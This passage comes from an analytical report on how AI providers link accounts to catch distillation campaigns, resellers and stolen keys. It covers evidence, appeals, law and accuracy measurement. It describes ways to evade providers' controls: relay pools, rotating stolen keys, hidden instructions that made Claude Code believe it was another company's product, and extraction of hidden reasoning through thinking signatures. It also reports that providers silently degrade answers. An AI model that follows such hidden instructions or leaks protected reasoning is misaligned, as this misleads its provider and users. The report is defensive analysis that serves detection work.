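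Counting the accounts that share each attribute identifies shared infrastructure that no list includes. But an AI company sees only its own customers, so it may see just ten accounts from a carrier address with 1,000 subscribers, as many as a small operator might run from one server. Giotsas and Fayed's finding about diversity suggests that a better test is whether the ten accounts use different clients, are active at different hours and do different work. An operator willing to maintain that much variety across its accounts would still pass this test.

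Requiring two signals with different origins would prevent many of the errors in the table. The incubator's card and address would count as one signal because they share an origin, as would a hosted product's client and prompt. But the rule would also miss many real links. In the worked example, a seed account shares its card with about 15 of the operator's other 49 accounts, and the card alone was enough to link them. It shares both its card and its address block with only about three.

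Evidence against a link can keep some honest customers from being wrongly linked. If two accounts belong to companies with separate registrations, staff and business histories, a shared VPN exit is very weak evidence that one actor controls both. But an AI company that treated separate registration as decisive would have missed the tie between MiniMax and its shell company. Years of ordinary business are harder to fake than a registration, so they deserve more weight.

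Expiry dates on links would have helped Raya Games. Almost all its ties to the former employee ended in March 2019, 33 months before Google closed the employee's account. With a half-life of one year, a link worth 21.5 bits would have fallen to 3.2 bits by then. But an operator can wait for links to fade, though idle accounts tie up money and may be closed in an unrelated purge.

Human review before banning a whole cluster takes time, during which the operator can move elsewhere. At ten minutes per account, reviewing 24,000 accounts would take 4,000 hours. A reviewer can save most of this time by checking the few links that join otherwise separate groups, such as the one between D and E, and by acting first on the accounts with direct evidence of abuse. However, accounts at the edge of the cluster then stay open longer, including some that belong to the operator.

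### What a wrongly linked customer can contest

YouTube's notice named the channel it had linked to Enderman's, so Enderman could at least dispute the connection. Popescu says Apple first mentioned the link two days after closing his account. AI companies may never tell customers about such a link. Anthropic lists repeated policy violations, unsupported locations and breaches of its terms as reasons for a ban, while OpenAI gives a longer list. Neither list includes a connection to another account.

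If a company names the other account, it may expose an unrelated customer, and it shows a real operator which detail to change next time. The company could instead reveal only the type of evidence, such as a shared payment card. An agency or the victim of a stolen card could then still explain the match, and an operator would learn somewhat less.

Both AI companies allow appeals. A banned Claude user can appeal through a form after logging in, and a member of an organisation on hold can request a review of the whole organisation. OpenAI asks for user and organisation identifiers, relevant context and details of any unrecognised charges. Amazon has demanded more of its marketplace sellers. In *My account was suspended because of an account I don't know*, a thread on its seller forum, an employee asks for evidence of when a past relationship with another account began and ended. In *Mehrere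 Verkäuferkonten bei Amazon*, another employee tells a seller to prove that two accounts are unrelated. Someone who has never met the other account's owner has very little evidence to submit.

Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals in the first half of 2026. About 11 per cent of appeals succeeded, up from 3 per cent in the previous half-year. These figures cannot be used to estimate how many bans resulted from false links, because they cover bans for every reason and omit wrongly banned customers who never appealed.

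The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as adopted in 2016, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If a company makes such a decision because a contract requires it, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. The person can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. Losing an account might be significant enough if it supports a freelancer's income, but may not be if it is used only for occasional chat. These rules may still apply if a human checks the decision only nominally. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, and a similar argument could apply to link scores that reviewers almost always follow. Companies such as Belo can't use these rights, because the GDPR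 protects only natural persons.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) protects business users, but it may not cover API accounts. Under the DSA, a hosting service that suspends an account over content that breaks the law or its terms must state the facts it relied on, whether it used automated means, and how to seek redress. Larger online platforms must also handle complaints free of charge, with human involvement. The DSA covers services that store or distribute users' information, and an API that returns answers to a customer's program doesn't fit that description well. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) places only some aspects of the Claude.ai website within the DSA's scope. Even if the DSA applied, a provider might not have to give reasons for a ban based on another account's conduct, because that duty concerns content that the suspended user provided.

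Businesses have sometimes turned to competition law instead. According to the German law firm LHR, a Munich court issued an injunction against Amazon in January 2021, finding that it had abused its market power by blocking a seller over review fraud without verifiable reasons. The court revoked the injunction in May after a hearing. In December a Frankfurt court issued two similar injunctions, and Amazon lifted the blocks. None of these cases concerned linked accounts. The argument also works only against a dominant company, and an AI customer can usually switch to another provider. Belo already had access to Google's Gemini, though switching would have meant losing its conversation histories and integrations.

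## Resellers, relays and stolen keys

Relays cause problems even when a provider links accounts correctly. One operator owns all the accounts in a relay's pool and chooses which account sends each request, but the relay's customers write the requests and use the answers. A provider that has found the whole pool still does not know how many people are behind the traffic, or which of them wrote each request.

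### How resold access reaches customers

Sellers open accounts with false details or steal existing ones. Relay operators pool these accounts, and storefronts sell access to a pool by the month, token or request. In 2026 Okta, which makes login software, found more than half a dozen such services on underground forums and messaging platforms. Discounts in this market range from 70 to 90 per cent.

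One of the services, Poison Claude, said on its website that it collected accounts that came with free credit, such as the $100 that AWS gives new customers, and charged 5 to 15 per cent of the official price per token. A customer paid in cryptocurrency and received a key for Poison Claude's own API, which forwarded each request through an account the customer never saw. An unprotected status page showed 881 users, 872 of them active.

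At those prices a $100 credit brings in only $5 to $15, so each account must cost less than that to create. A phone verification costs 26 cents, which is well below that limit. Accounts in such a pool probably stop being used one after another as their credit runs out and new ones replace them. If they are Bedrock accounts, AWS would have to look for this pattern, because Anthropic sees neither the registrations nor the prompts.

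The security company SOCRadar lists professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists among the relays' users, many of them in countries where the models are unavailable. A reseller can read these users' prompts or quietly substitute a cheaper model. Anthropic describes a group whose customers paid for Claude but received answers from another model. The customers also installed software that stole their Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. A relay's pool can therefore include accounts stolen from another reseller's customers.

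### The September 2026 advisory

The usual name for a relay that serves the Chinese market is "transfer station". It appears in advisory AA26-251A of 8 September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). (CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency.) The agencies accuse six Chinese companies of using such relays, along with cloud platforms and gateways, to distil American models. They also describe a simpler arrangement, in which a company buys premium subscriptions in bulk and shares them among its developers. China's commerce ministry denied the allegations, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*

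The agencies advise AI companies to monitor the ratio of subscriptions to usage, new accounts that reach maximum usage immediately, and throughput on the scale of a large business. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists further indicators from the advisory: continuous use without idle periods, coordinated behaviour across a pool, and sudden changes in identifying metadata.

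The first three signs could easily come from a subscription that ten people share, one developer who runs many agents in parallel, or a company that has just moved its work from another provider. Continuous use fits an automated queue better than a relay with live customers, because use by live customers should drop when they sleep. A sudden change in metadata may mean somebody has sold the account, or only that its owner has a new laptop. The signs are more useful in combination, but even then they point to a shared account or a pool, not to a particular company.

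The agencies say that when a provider blocks one access path, the operators' software automatically switches to another. The agencies therefore want model developers, cloud platforms and gateways to compare what they each see.

### Relays in Anthropic's investigations

Anthropic discovered that Moonshot had been using Claude to answer some users of its own Kimi models. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests through a proxy network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. If the requests were spread evenly, each account sent about 56, or fewer than six a day. At that rate, no account would come near its maximum usage, so limits on individual accounts would not catch the relay.

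DeepSeek relayed requests more selectively. It checked customers' requests for text that identified coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode, then forwarded those of selected users to Claude. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own MiMo models, saved the conversations, and later replayed them through Claude to produce training data.

| Operator | Who wrote the requests | Who used the answers | Accounts | Volume |
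|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi customers | Customers, and Moonshot for training | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 requests in 10 days |
| DeepSeek | Customers with certain coding tools | Customers, and DeepSeek for training | Not given | Not given for the relay alone |
| Xiaomi | MiMo customers, at an earlier date | Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 requests in 20 days |
| Zhipu | Zhipu's own software | Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 exchanges in 10 days |
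| Reseller in a biology case | More than a dozen unrelated customers | Customers | 1 | Tens of thousands of messages in days |

*Four relays or replays of customers' requests, with Zhipu's own distillation pipeline for comparison.*

Zhipu, which the advisory calls Z.AI, used its 273 accounts for a single task, cleaning up reasoning it had already extracted from Claude. The accounts averaged about 2,800 exchanges each, 50 times as many as the accounts in Moonshot's relay.

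Even a provider that has linked all of a relay's accounts can miss a laboratory that benefits from the relay, because the laboratory can buy transcripts without controlling any of the accounts that produced them. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors, who had obtained them from intermediaries.

### Separating the operator from the customers

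The operator supplies the payment card, IP address, connection to the provider and program that distributes the requests, so those signals lead to the operator. In the biology case, somebody had created the account with a random email address shortly before using it. Anthropic traced the operator's logins to proxies that a banned account farm had also used.

To tell a relay's customers apart, a provider can look at the subject, language, project names and writing style of their requests, and at any library headers that the relay passes on. In about an hour, one customer of the biology relay had Claude write a whole grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic does not explain how it separated this customer from the others, but an application that describes a laboratory and its planned experiments is much easier to link to one customer than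 a maths problem is.

If a relay assigns requests to accounts at random, two requests on the same account are no more likely to come from the same customer than any two in the pool. With 872 equally active customers, the odds that they do are 1 to 871, or −9.8 bits. A match in writing style worth 3 bits improves the odds only to about 1 to 109. If half of all pairs of requests by one customer share a private project name, but only one in 100,000 pairs by different customers do, a match on the name alone would raise the odds to 57 to 1 in favour.

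Conversations can provide stronger evidence. A program that uses an API typically resends the earlier part of a conversation with each new message. If the relay switches accounts mid-conversation, the new account sends text that the model just wrote for the old one. This links the two accounts to each other and both requests to one customer. A relay can avoid creating this evidence by keeping each conversation on one account.

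Claude's "thinking signatures", which are references it returns in place of its raw reasoning, could also help link accounts. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved signatures and, in new sessions, induced Claude to convert them back into the reasoning. If a signature issued to one account turns up on another, the two accounts are very probably connected. The same actor may not control both, however, because one account's owner may have bought the other's transcripts.

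### Why forwarded requests look ordinary

Moonshot's customers were real people with real work, so their requests resembled those of Claude's own customers. A test based on content has to find some difference between the two. For any such test,

*P*(alarm for relay) ≤ *P*(alarm for ordinary traffic) + *δ*,

where *δ* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two kinds of traffic give to any one event. If a test may raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary windows of traffic, and *δ* is 0.02, it can detect at most 3 per cent of the relay's windows. If the relay forwards a random sample of ordinary requests, *δ* is zero, and the test does no better than chance.

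A campaign that writes its own prompts has to use up requests on padding to disguise itself this way, and the padding adds little to the student model's training. A relay's customers supply ordinary-looking requests and may even pay for them, and the relay can save the answers for training.

In practice, some differences may remain. DeepSeek's selection would produce an unusually high share of coding work. Some customers may address Claude as Kimi, and the agencies report that MiniMax used hidden instructions to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product, but many honest companies also give Claude another name in their own products. Xiaomi's replays might be easier to recognise by their timing than by their content, since nobody was waiting to read one answer before writing the next message. Stylometry would be misleading there because it would indicate hundreds of writers in at least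 a dozen languages, although Xiaomi alone had decided to send the requests.

### Two actors on one account

A stolen key creates the opposite problem, because the owner and the thief share one account. Keys are easy to find. Okta examined a free sample of data that malware had taken from 5,871 computers and found 24 API keys that still worked. The sample also contained 561 Anthropic login tokens, 164 of which had not expired.

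Anthropic says that a thief can sell a stolen key or use it at the owner's expense, and that the activity will appear to be the owner's. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating among them so that the traffic blended in with each owner's.

One sign of theft is a second pattern of use alongside the first. The owner's client, IP addresses and working hours continue to appear, while a new client sends different work from somewhere else. After a sale, the old pattern usually stops. Lee's *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection* gives the example of an account opened from New York, London and San Francisco within five minutes. This would be strange for one person at a browser but normal for a company with servers in three cities. Thieves can also hide their location by using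 a proxy near the owner.

The key owner's history is therefore a better baseline than the behaviour of customers in general. The test that compares a window of queries with past traffic could use only that account's traffic, so sudden queries about hacking hotels would stand out on an accounting firm's key. The test would work less well against the hacktivist, who might send few queries through any one key.

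Theft also creates false links between accounts. When the ShinyHunters affiliates obtained a victim's key, they moved their attacks to it, so the same tools and prompts would have stopped on one account and resumed on another. A provider could reasonably conclude that one actor sent both sets of requests. But if it linked the accounts, it would tie the victim to the attackers, and if one thief used 20 stolen keys, it would tie the 20 victims to each other. The provider should instead link only the attackers' sessions and leave out the owner's.

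### Who bears the cost of each response

Closing a pool stops the most traffic at once. It also cuts off the owners of any stolen accounts in the pool and every customer of the relay, including students who did nothing worse than buy cheap access. The operator may recover sooner than these people do. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities.

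When a provider traces a single customer of a relay, the other customers keep their access, but an investigator has to read many people's requests to tell them apart. One of Moonshot's customers, an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company, exposed several companies' internal code and working passwords and had no way of knowing that Claude was processing them. Even after a successful trace, the provider has no account to ban, because the customer doesn't have one. It can block similar requests or inform the authorities, but the relay meanwhile stays open to everyone else, including more dangerous customers.

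When a key is stolen, notifying the owner is usually the least harmful response. Okta reports that theft cost one organisation nearly $1 million and left a software architect with a bill for $25,000. Some providers log affected users out and remove their payment cards. Cancelling a key can interrupt the owner's product, though, and a new login may not be safe if malware is still on the computer. A dishonest operator can also claim that a thief sent the offending requests. That claim is more believable if the account has a long history of other work that continued throughout the abuse.

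The agencies also recommend altering the answers without telling the operator, and Help Net Security reports that suspected operators may get a less capable model. The altered or weaker answers are less useful for training, but a relay's customers receive them too, and might rely on worse code or analysis without knowing why. If a key is stolen and the provider applies the change to the whole account, the owner gets the same poor answers as the thief. A customer the provider has linked by mistake is worse off than one it has banned, because there is no notice to appeal against.

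## Measuring accuracy when the true owners are unknown

A provider can link accounts falsely, or miss real links, for years without noticing. Customers can't complain about false links they never learn of, and operators have no reason to report links the provider missed. To measure these errors, the provider needs a definition of accuracy. It also needs some accounts whose owners it knows, which are much harder to get.

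### Scoring the same mistake in different ways

Pairwise precision is the share of account pairs in the system's clusters that really belong to the same actor. Pairwise recall is the share of all same-actor pairs that the system puts in the same cluster.

B-cubed scoring calculates precision and recall for each account. An account's precision is the share of its cluster that belongs to the same actor, and its recall is the share of that actor's accounts that are in the cluster. The usual score averages these over all accounts, but *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (Binette, Baek and colleagues, 2024) averages over actors instead. Cluster-level scores count a cluster as correct only if it contains all of one actor's accounts and no others. Cluster precision is the share of the system's clusters that are correct, and cluster recall is the share of actors whose accounts form a correct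 cluster.

Suppose two operators have 50 accounts each and 450 honest customers have two each, for a total of 1,000 accounts and 2,900 same-actor pairs. One system makes a single error, a false link that merges the two operators. A second system makes no false links but fails to link the two accounts of 225 honest customers.

| Measure | One bad merge | 225 customers split |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise precision | 54% | 100% |
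| Pairwise recall | 100% | 92% |
| B-cubed precision | 95% | 100% |
| B-cubed recall | 100% | 77.5% |
| Cluster precision | 99.8% | 34% |
| Cluster recall | 99.6% | 50% |

*Scores for two systems on the same 1,000 accounts, with B-cubed averaged over accounts.*

The merge creates 50 × 50 = 2,500 false pairs, so pairwise precision falls to 2,900/5,400, or 54 per cent. Cluster precision barely changes, because 450 of the system's 451 clusters are still correct. For decisions about bans, B-cubed precision is probably the most useful of these scores, since it reflects how many accounts are grouped with accounts belonging to someone else. A provider could also give some accounts more weight than others, as *ABCDE* (2024) does with items in a cluster, so that a mistake about a hospital's account counts for more than one about a dormant account.

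Accuracy on separate pairs can be a poor measure of cluster accuracy. On a benchmark of five million records, the best classifier that Pavani and colleagues trained reached an F1 of 0.993 on held-out data. When they grouped the records by connected components, pairwise precision was 0.001, compared with 0.5 for a method that attached each record only to its best match. For this reason, *ICE-ID* (2025), a paper on a dataset of historical census records, recommends reporting both pairwise and cluster scores.

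### Sampling whole clusters

Having analysts label random pairs is a poor way to estimate these scores, because pairs with the same owner are so rare. In the earlier example of a million accounts, the operator's 1,225 pairs are about 2.5 in every billion. An analyst who labelled 10,000 random pairs would have about a 1 in 40,000 chance of seeing one of them. Labelling only pairs that the system has linked gives a fair estimate of precision, but it doesn't show how many links the system missed, because those are among the other 500 billion pairs.

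Binette and colleagues recommend choosing a random record and finding every other record of the same person or organisation. If a database has 1,000,010 records and one person has ten of them, finding all ten identifies 45 matching pairs and 10 million non-matching ones.

The results need weights, because a random account is more likely to belong to an actor with many accounts. In the example with 1,000 accounts, a tenth of random draws lead to operators with 50 accounts each and the rest to customers with two each. A simple average over the draws gives 6.8 accounts per actor, but the true average is 2.2. Dividing each sampled actor's contribution by its number of accounts, *s*, removes this bias.

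Precision needs a further correction for false links to accounts outside the sample. Let *w* be the number of pairs that the system correctly puts together among a sampled actor's accounts, and *o* the number of false pairs between those accounts and anybody else's. The estimate is

precision = Σ(*w*/*s*) / Σ((*w* + *o*/2)/*s*),

where the sums run over the sampled actors. Each false pair counts half because it has two ends, and a sample could reach it from either. For a merged operator, *w* is 1,225, *o* is 2,500 and *s* is 50, so the operator adds 24.5 to the top and 49.5 to the bottom. Each honest customer adds 0.5 to both. With a tenth of the draws from operators, the averages are 2.9 and 5.4, which gives the correct 54 per cent.

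An analyst who looked only at pairs within the sample would estimate precision at 100 per cent if the sample happened to include one operator and not the other. In *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms*, Binette, York and colleagues (2022) tested an algorithm with a true precision of 52 per cent. Estimates made this way were usually close to 100 per cent and never below 80.

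They then applied the corrected method to PatentsView, a public database that groups US patents by inventor. Two staff members independently traced 100 inventors' patents. Their work gave precision estimates of 88 and 87 per cent and recall estimates of 95 and 96 per cent, whereas naive precision had been nearly perfect on every benchmark. A hundred is a small sample, since Binette and colleagues needed 400 to 800 for reliable confidence intervals in the 2024 simulations. Some samples of 200 contained no missed links at all, so estimated recall was 100 per cent with a standard error of zero.

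An AI provider would find this harder. PatentsView's staff could search for an inventor's name, but an operator's accounts have no name in common. The staff also began with the system's own clusters and did not expect to find every error, so their estimates may be slightly optimistic. With operators who hide, recall estimates could be far too high. Random sampling would also seldom find a given operator, since 800 accounts drawn from a million have only about a 4 per cent chance of including any of that operator's 50. The provider can sample suspicious accounts more often and give them less weight, so that an account made 100 times as likely to be chosen counts a hundredth as much.

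### Substitutes for the truth

A provider's staff can open accounts, hide the connection between them with varying care, and count how many the system links. The provider then knows for certain which accounts belong together, and the test covers blocking as well as scoring, so it can expose missed links that no reviewer would find. But staff can imitate only the operators they know about, and their company cards may make the accounts unusually easy to link. Simulated campaigns have similar problems. For the study of prompts, Khilar built the accounts from queries drawn from many users instead of whole weeks of one user's activity, and notes that this distorts some results in an unknown direction. Planting twenty operators with five accounts each is more informative than planting one with a hundred, because all the accounts of one operator reflect the same habits.

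Customers who declare several keys supply many more examples. The provider can hide the organisation's name and check whether the system still links the keys. However, honest customers don't disguise themselves, so this test will overstate recall for operators who do. One organisation may also cover several actors, such as an agency's clients.

Identity checks can confirm that one person owns two accounts, but accounts registered with different passports may still belong to one actor, because an operator can pay other people to register. Customers who have passed a check may also differ from those who haven't. *Probabilistic linkage with graphs*, for example, examines South African HIV records, about 85 per cent of which lack a unique identifier. The records that have one may be easier to link even without using it.

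Confessions and court records can reveal accounts that no signal had connected. They are probably the best evidence for a single campaign, but they cover only operators who were caught, often years later. A defendant may also admit only what prosecutors can already prove.

Analysts' labels are quicker to get but less independent. An analyst who sees the same card and address as the system may be misled by the same incubator, and two analysts can agree and both be wrong. Language models are no better at flagging their own likely errors. In *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* (2026), one model decided whether records belonged in clusters of eight or more. It put the probability of a match at 99.99 per cent or higher in 83 per cent of its wrong decisions.

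Labels from past investigations over-represent the kinds of operator the provider already knows how to catch, so they make recall look too high. *Botcha* (2021), a study of bot detection, tries to correct a similar bias, which arises because the visitors known to be human are not a random sample of all human visitors.

Successful appeals give a lower bound on false links, provided that reviewers reinstate only customers who were wrongly linked. Suppose a provider bans 2,000 accounts because of links, 100 of the owners appeal, and 30 succeed. At least 1.5 per cent of the accounts were wrongly linked. The figure would be 30 per cent if the other 1,900 were wrongly linked at the same rate as those whose owners appealed, but it is likely to be lower, because honest customers are probably more likely to appeal than operators.

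A provider can also leave one signal out of the system and use it as a test. Suppose it links accounts without looking at cards, then finds that 24 per cent of the linked pairs share a card. If 30 per cent of same-actor pairs share a card and unrelated pairs almost never do, precision is about 0.24/0.30, or 80 per cent. But operators who are careless enough to be linked by other signals are probably careless with cards too, so the rate among correctly linked pairs may be higher than 30 per cent. If it is 40 per cent, precision is only 60 per cent. False links between tenants of an incubator will also look correct if the tenants share a card as well as an address.

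### Estimating how many accounts are missing

Capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals, estimates what two searches have both missed. Suppose payment links find 400 of a campaign's accounts, timing finds 300, and 120 are on both lists. Timing found 120 of the 400 payment-linked accounts, or 30 per cent. If it also found 30 per cent of the whole campaign, the campaign has

400 × 300 / 120 = 1,000 accounts.

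The two lists contain 580 different accounts, so about 420 are still missing. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, which uses the same method to count patients, gives a version with less bias in small samples:

*N* = (*L*₁ + 1)(*L*₂ + 1)/(*a* + 1) − 1,

where *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *a* is the overlap. Here it gives 997, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 882 to 1,111.

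That interval covers only sampling error. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* lists four assumptions behind the method: the population is closed, the matches between lists are reliable, the lists are independent, and every case is equally likely to appear on a given list. Account numbers make the lists easy to match, but a campaign that replaces banned accounts is not a closed population. The accounts on each list must also belong to the campaign, because false links make it look larger. If 60 of the accounts that only timing found belong to strangers, the correct calculation is 400 × 240 / 120 = 800.

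The lists are unlikely to be independent, because an operator who reuses cards may also use an ordinary dispatcher. Let *k* be how many times more often accounts appear on both lists than independence would predict. If payment finds a share *p* of the *N* accounts and timing finds a share *q*, the overlap is *kpqN*, and the estimate is

(*pN* × *qN*) / (*kpqN*) = *N*/*k*.

With *k* at 1.5, a result of 1,000 means the campaign really has 1,500 accounts. This could happen if 1,000 accounts were run carelessly and another 500 each had its own card and a fixed worker. Matching by payment might find 40 per cent of the careless accounts and matching by timing 30 per cent, which would produce the numbers in the example, while the careful 500 would appear on neither list.

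The estimate can also be too high if the provider bans the payment-linked accounts before it has enough timing data on them, because the overlap will then be too small. Using those accounts as the seed for the timing search would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

A third list can expose some of this dependence. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* compared three sources of breast cancer cases. Two pairs of sources gave estimates of 814 and 766, but the third pair gave 958. The sources in that pair shared fewer cases than expected, so the researchers merged them, and the estimate became 803. A provider could use matching prompts as its third list. That would not reveal accounts that all three searches miss, so it is safer to report a range. If *k* could plausibly lie between 1 and 2, the example gives 1,000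 to 2,000 accounts before sampling error. This range is similar in approach to the intervals in *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020).

### A bound on abuse without labels

It is also possible to estimate how much abuse there is without identifying any of it. Herley (2026), in *Estimating the Amount of Script-generated Traffic in a Mixture*, treats traffic as a mixture,

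Observed = *α* · Clean + (1 − *α*) · Bot,

and looks for the largest share *α* that could be clean. The method needs two features that are independent of each other in clean traffic. Herley's example is geography and time, since the mix of places that real users come from stays much the same.

Suppose a provider gets 1,000 sign-ups over two similar weeks:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 350 | 350 |
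| Country B | 50 | 250 |

*Illustrative sign-ups, with a sudden increase from one country.*

If country and week are independent among honest customers, the two rows of the clean table must be proportional (a rank-one matrix). The largest such table that fits inside the observed one has 350 and 350 in the first row and 50 and 50 in the second, a total of 800, or 80 per cent of the sign-ups. At least 20 per cent of the sign-ups are therefore abusive.

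The true share may be much higher, because an operator who copies the normal mix of countries every week adds nothing to the bound. The bound also fails if the independence assumption is false, for example because a university in Country B started a course in the second week. Random variation also creates small departures from independence, which Herley's confidence intervals allow for. In a test on Twitter, the method put the share of bots among followers at over 90 per cent for accounts for sale with large followings, and under 20 per cent for academic conferences and well-known researchers.

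An AI provider could compare such a bound with its own clusters. If at least 20 per cent of sign-ups are abusive and the provider's clusters of abusive accounts contain only 5 per cent of sign-ups, the clusters miss at least three-quarters of the abusive ones. The provider would have to choose the features carefully, since nearly all API traffic comes from scripts, most of them legitimate. The bound also can't show how many actors are responsible or which accounts they control.

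### False alarms and independent weeks

To measure false alarms, a provider can run its detector on random groups of real accounts. Suppose one operator has 50 of a million accounts and everyone else has only one. A group of 40 accounts contains 780 pairs, so the chance that it includes two of the operator's accounts is about 1 in 520,000, and practically every alarm is false. Even with a thousand such operators, the chance that a group includes two accounts from the same operator is only about 1 in 520. In this test, Khilar's timing software left at least 96 per cent of groups unflagged.

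Random groups of accounts rarely contain a whole innocent group, such as a class or team, so they are too easy a test for a system that searches for the most coordinated accounts. A test of the whole search has to use all the accounts active in real weeks. In the study of prompts, Khilar found that thresholds based on resampling individual accounts produced too many false alarms, because resampling breaks up the innocent groups.

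Whole weeks are scarce. In one of those experiments, the detector raised no false alarm in 960 windows of traffic without a campaign. If the windows were independent, the 95 per cent upper bound on the false-alarm rate would be the value of *p* for which

(1 − *p*)⁹⁶⁰ = 0.05,

or about 0.3 per cent. But all 960 windows came from the same 24 weeks, an average of 40 per week. Windows from one week share the same homework deadlines, product launches and news, so if one is free of false alarms, the others probably are too. Khilar therefore counts weeks. Solving (1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.05 gives a bound of about 12 per cent, 40 times higher.

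The true rate may be far below 12 per cent, but 24 weeks are too few to show that. To lower the bound to 1 per cent, the provider would need 299 weeks, or nearly six years, without a false alarm. Dividing each week into more windows wouldn't help.

### Drift and adaptation

Six years of data would bring another problem, because customers change over time. Thresholds that Khilar set once, on early weeks, produced false alarms in 12 per cent of later weeks, although the target was 1 per cent. Pavani and colleagues warn that a classifier with 99 per cent precision in validation can get worse when customers start to fill in different fields.

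Simple statistics can give an early warning of linking errors. Binette and colleagues track the average size of PatentsView's clusters and the share of records linked to at least one other. Both jumped around 2021, when the algorithm changed. To separate the effect of the algorithm from that of new patents, they followed a fixed set of records from before August 2017. The average cluster size in that set moved outside the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true value, so changes meant to cope with new data had also altered how older records were grouped. An AI provider could track a fixed set of accounts in the same way. It could also keep frozen copies of its baseline traffic, in case an operator is slowly changing what counts as normal.

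Unlike patent inventors, operators also change their behaviour in response to bans. Suppose 30 per cent of same-actor account pairs share a payment card until the provider starts banning accounts for sharing cards, and operators then cut the rate to 3 per cent. The system would score just as well on last year's campaigns, but in current traffic it would find only a tenth as many pairs through cards. A fairer test uses campaigns that somebody discovered later by other means, and gives the system only the data it had at the time.

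A provider can also reserve one signal, such as timing, for measurement and never ban anyone because of it. In the capture-recapture example, payment links found 120 of the 300 accounts that timing found, or 40 per cent. If that share fell to 10 per cent over a few months, operators would probably be getting better at separating their cards. A fall in the number of payment links alone could just mean that there were fewer campaigns. The drawback is that the provider has to leave open some accounts that timing has linked to a campaign. Operators may also start to disguise their timing even if no one is banned for it, since they can read Khilar's paper too.

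## From a cluster to a named campaign and a decision

Once a provider has grouped some accounts and roughly estimated how often its links are wrong, it has to decide what to claim about the group. It can claim that one actor controls the accounts, that they pursue one purpose (which makes them a campaign), or that a particular organisation is responsible. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a relay's accounts have one operator but hundreds of purposes. The two groups that targeted the dissident Li Ying had much the same purpose but may have had different operators.

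| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One actor controls the accounts | Shared cards, hand-offs between keys, private tool definitions | Mistaking a reseller's equipment for the customer's |
| The accounts pursue one purpose | The same task, victims or method on many accounts | Treating a popular technique as one campaign |
| A named organisation is responsible | Staff logins, office addresses, internal documents | Extending evidence about a few accounts to all of them |

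*Three claims about a group of accounts.*

Purpose is hard to judge in distillation cases because the technique itself is legitimate. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation, and the two can involve identical requests. China's commerce ministry called distillation a widely used and neutral technique when it rejected the September advisory, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

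OpenAI has since changed its usage policies so that it has less to prove. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), reports that the new policies took effect on 20 November. They forbid using OpenAI's models to produce training data for a competing model, even on someone else's behalf, and require anyone who resells direct access to get approval first. OpenAI can therefore close an unapproved relay without finding out which laboratory bought the answers.

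An attribution can also be incomplete. In OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026), the case of the cartoons against American tariffs, the users wrote in Simplified Chinese and often used terms typical of China's public security system. OpenAI concluded that the accounts probably originated in China and served the interests of its ruling party, but could not establish which institution the operators belonged to.

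OpenAI also connected the campaign to accounts on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT user data had leaked. None of those accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the company relied on their behaviour on X to make the link. They repeatedly amplified the campaign's posts, and accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. This is better evidence than the reposted images that OpenAI found insufficient to tie the campaign to an older operation, but a contractor who sells reposts to several clients could produce the same pattern.

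### OpenAI's September 2026 disclosure

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, makes all three claims with varying confidence. It describes an effort to extract "protected reasoning", the model's internal record of how it works through a task. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* gives the figures. The activity began at a low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern, or about four each. OpenAI then found related prompts across more than 15,000 users, and says it had fully disrupted the cluster by 28 July.

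Johnson (2026), in the CyberScoop news article *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, writes that the number of suspicious users "had climbed" to 15,000. The Tribune's account suggests that the number rose because OpenAI searched more widely, rather than because the campaign grew. A wider search usually accepts weaker resemblances, so the roughly 11,000 additional users are probably less certain to belong to the campaign than the first 4,000.

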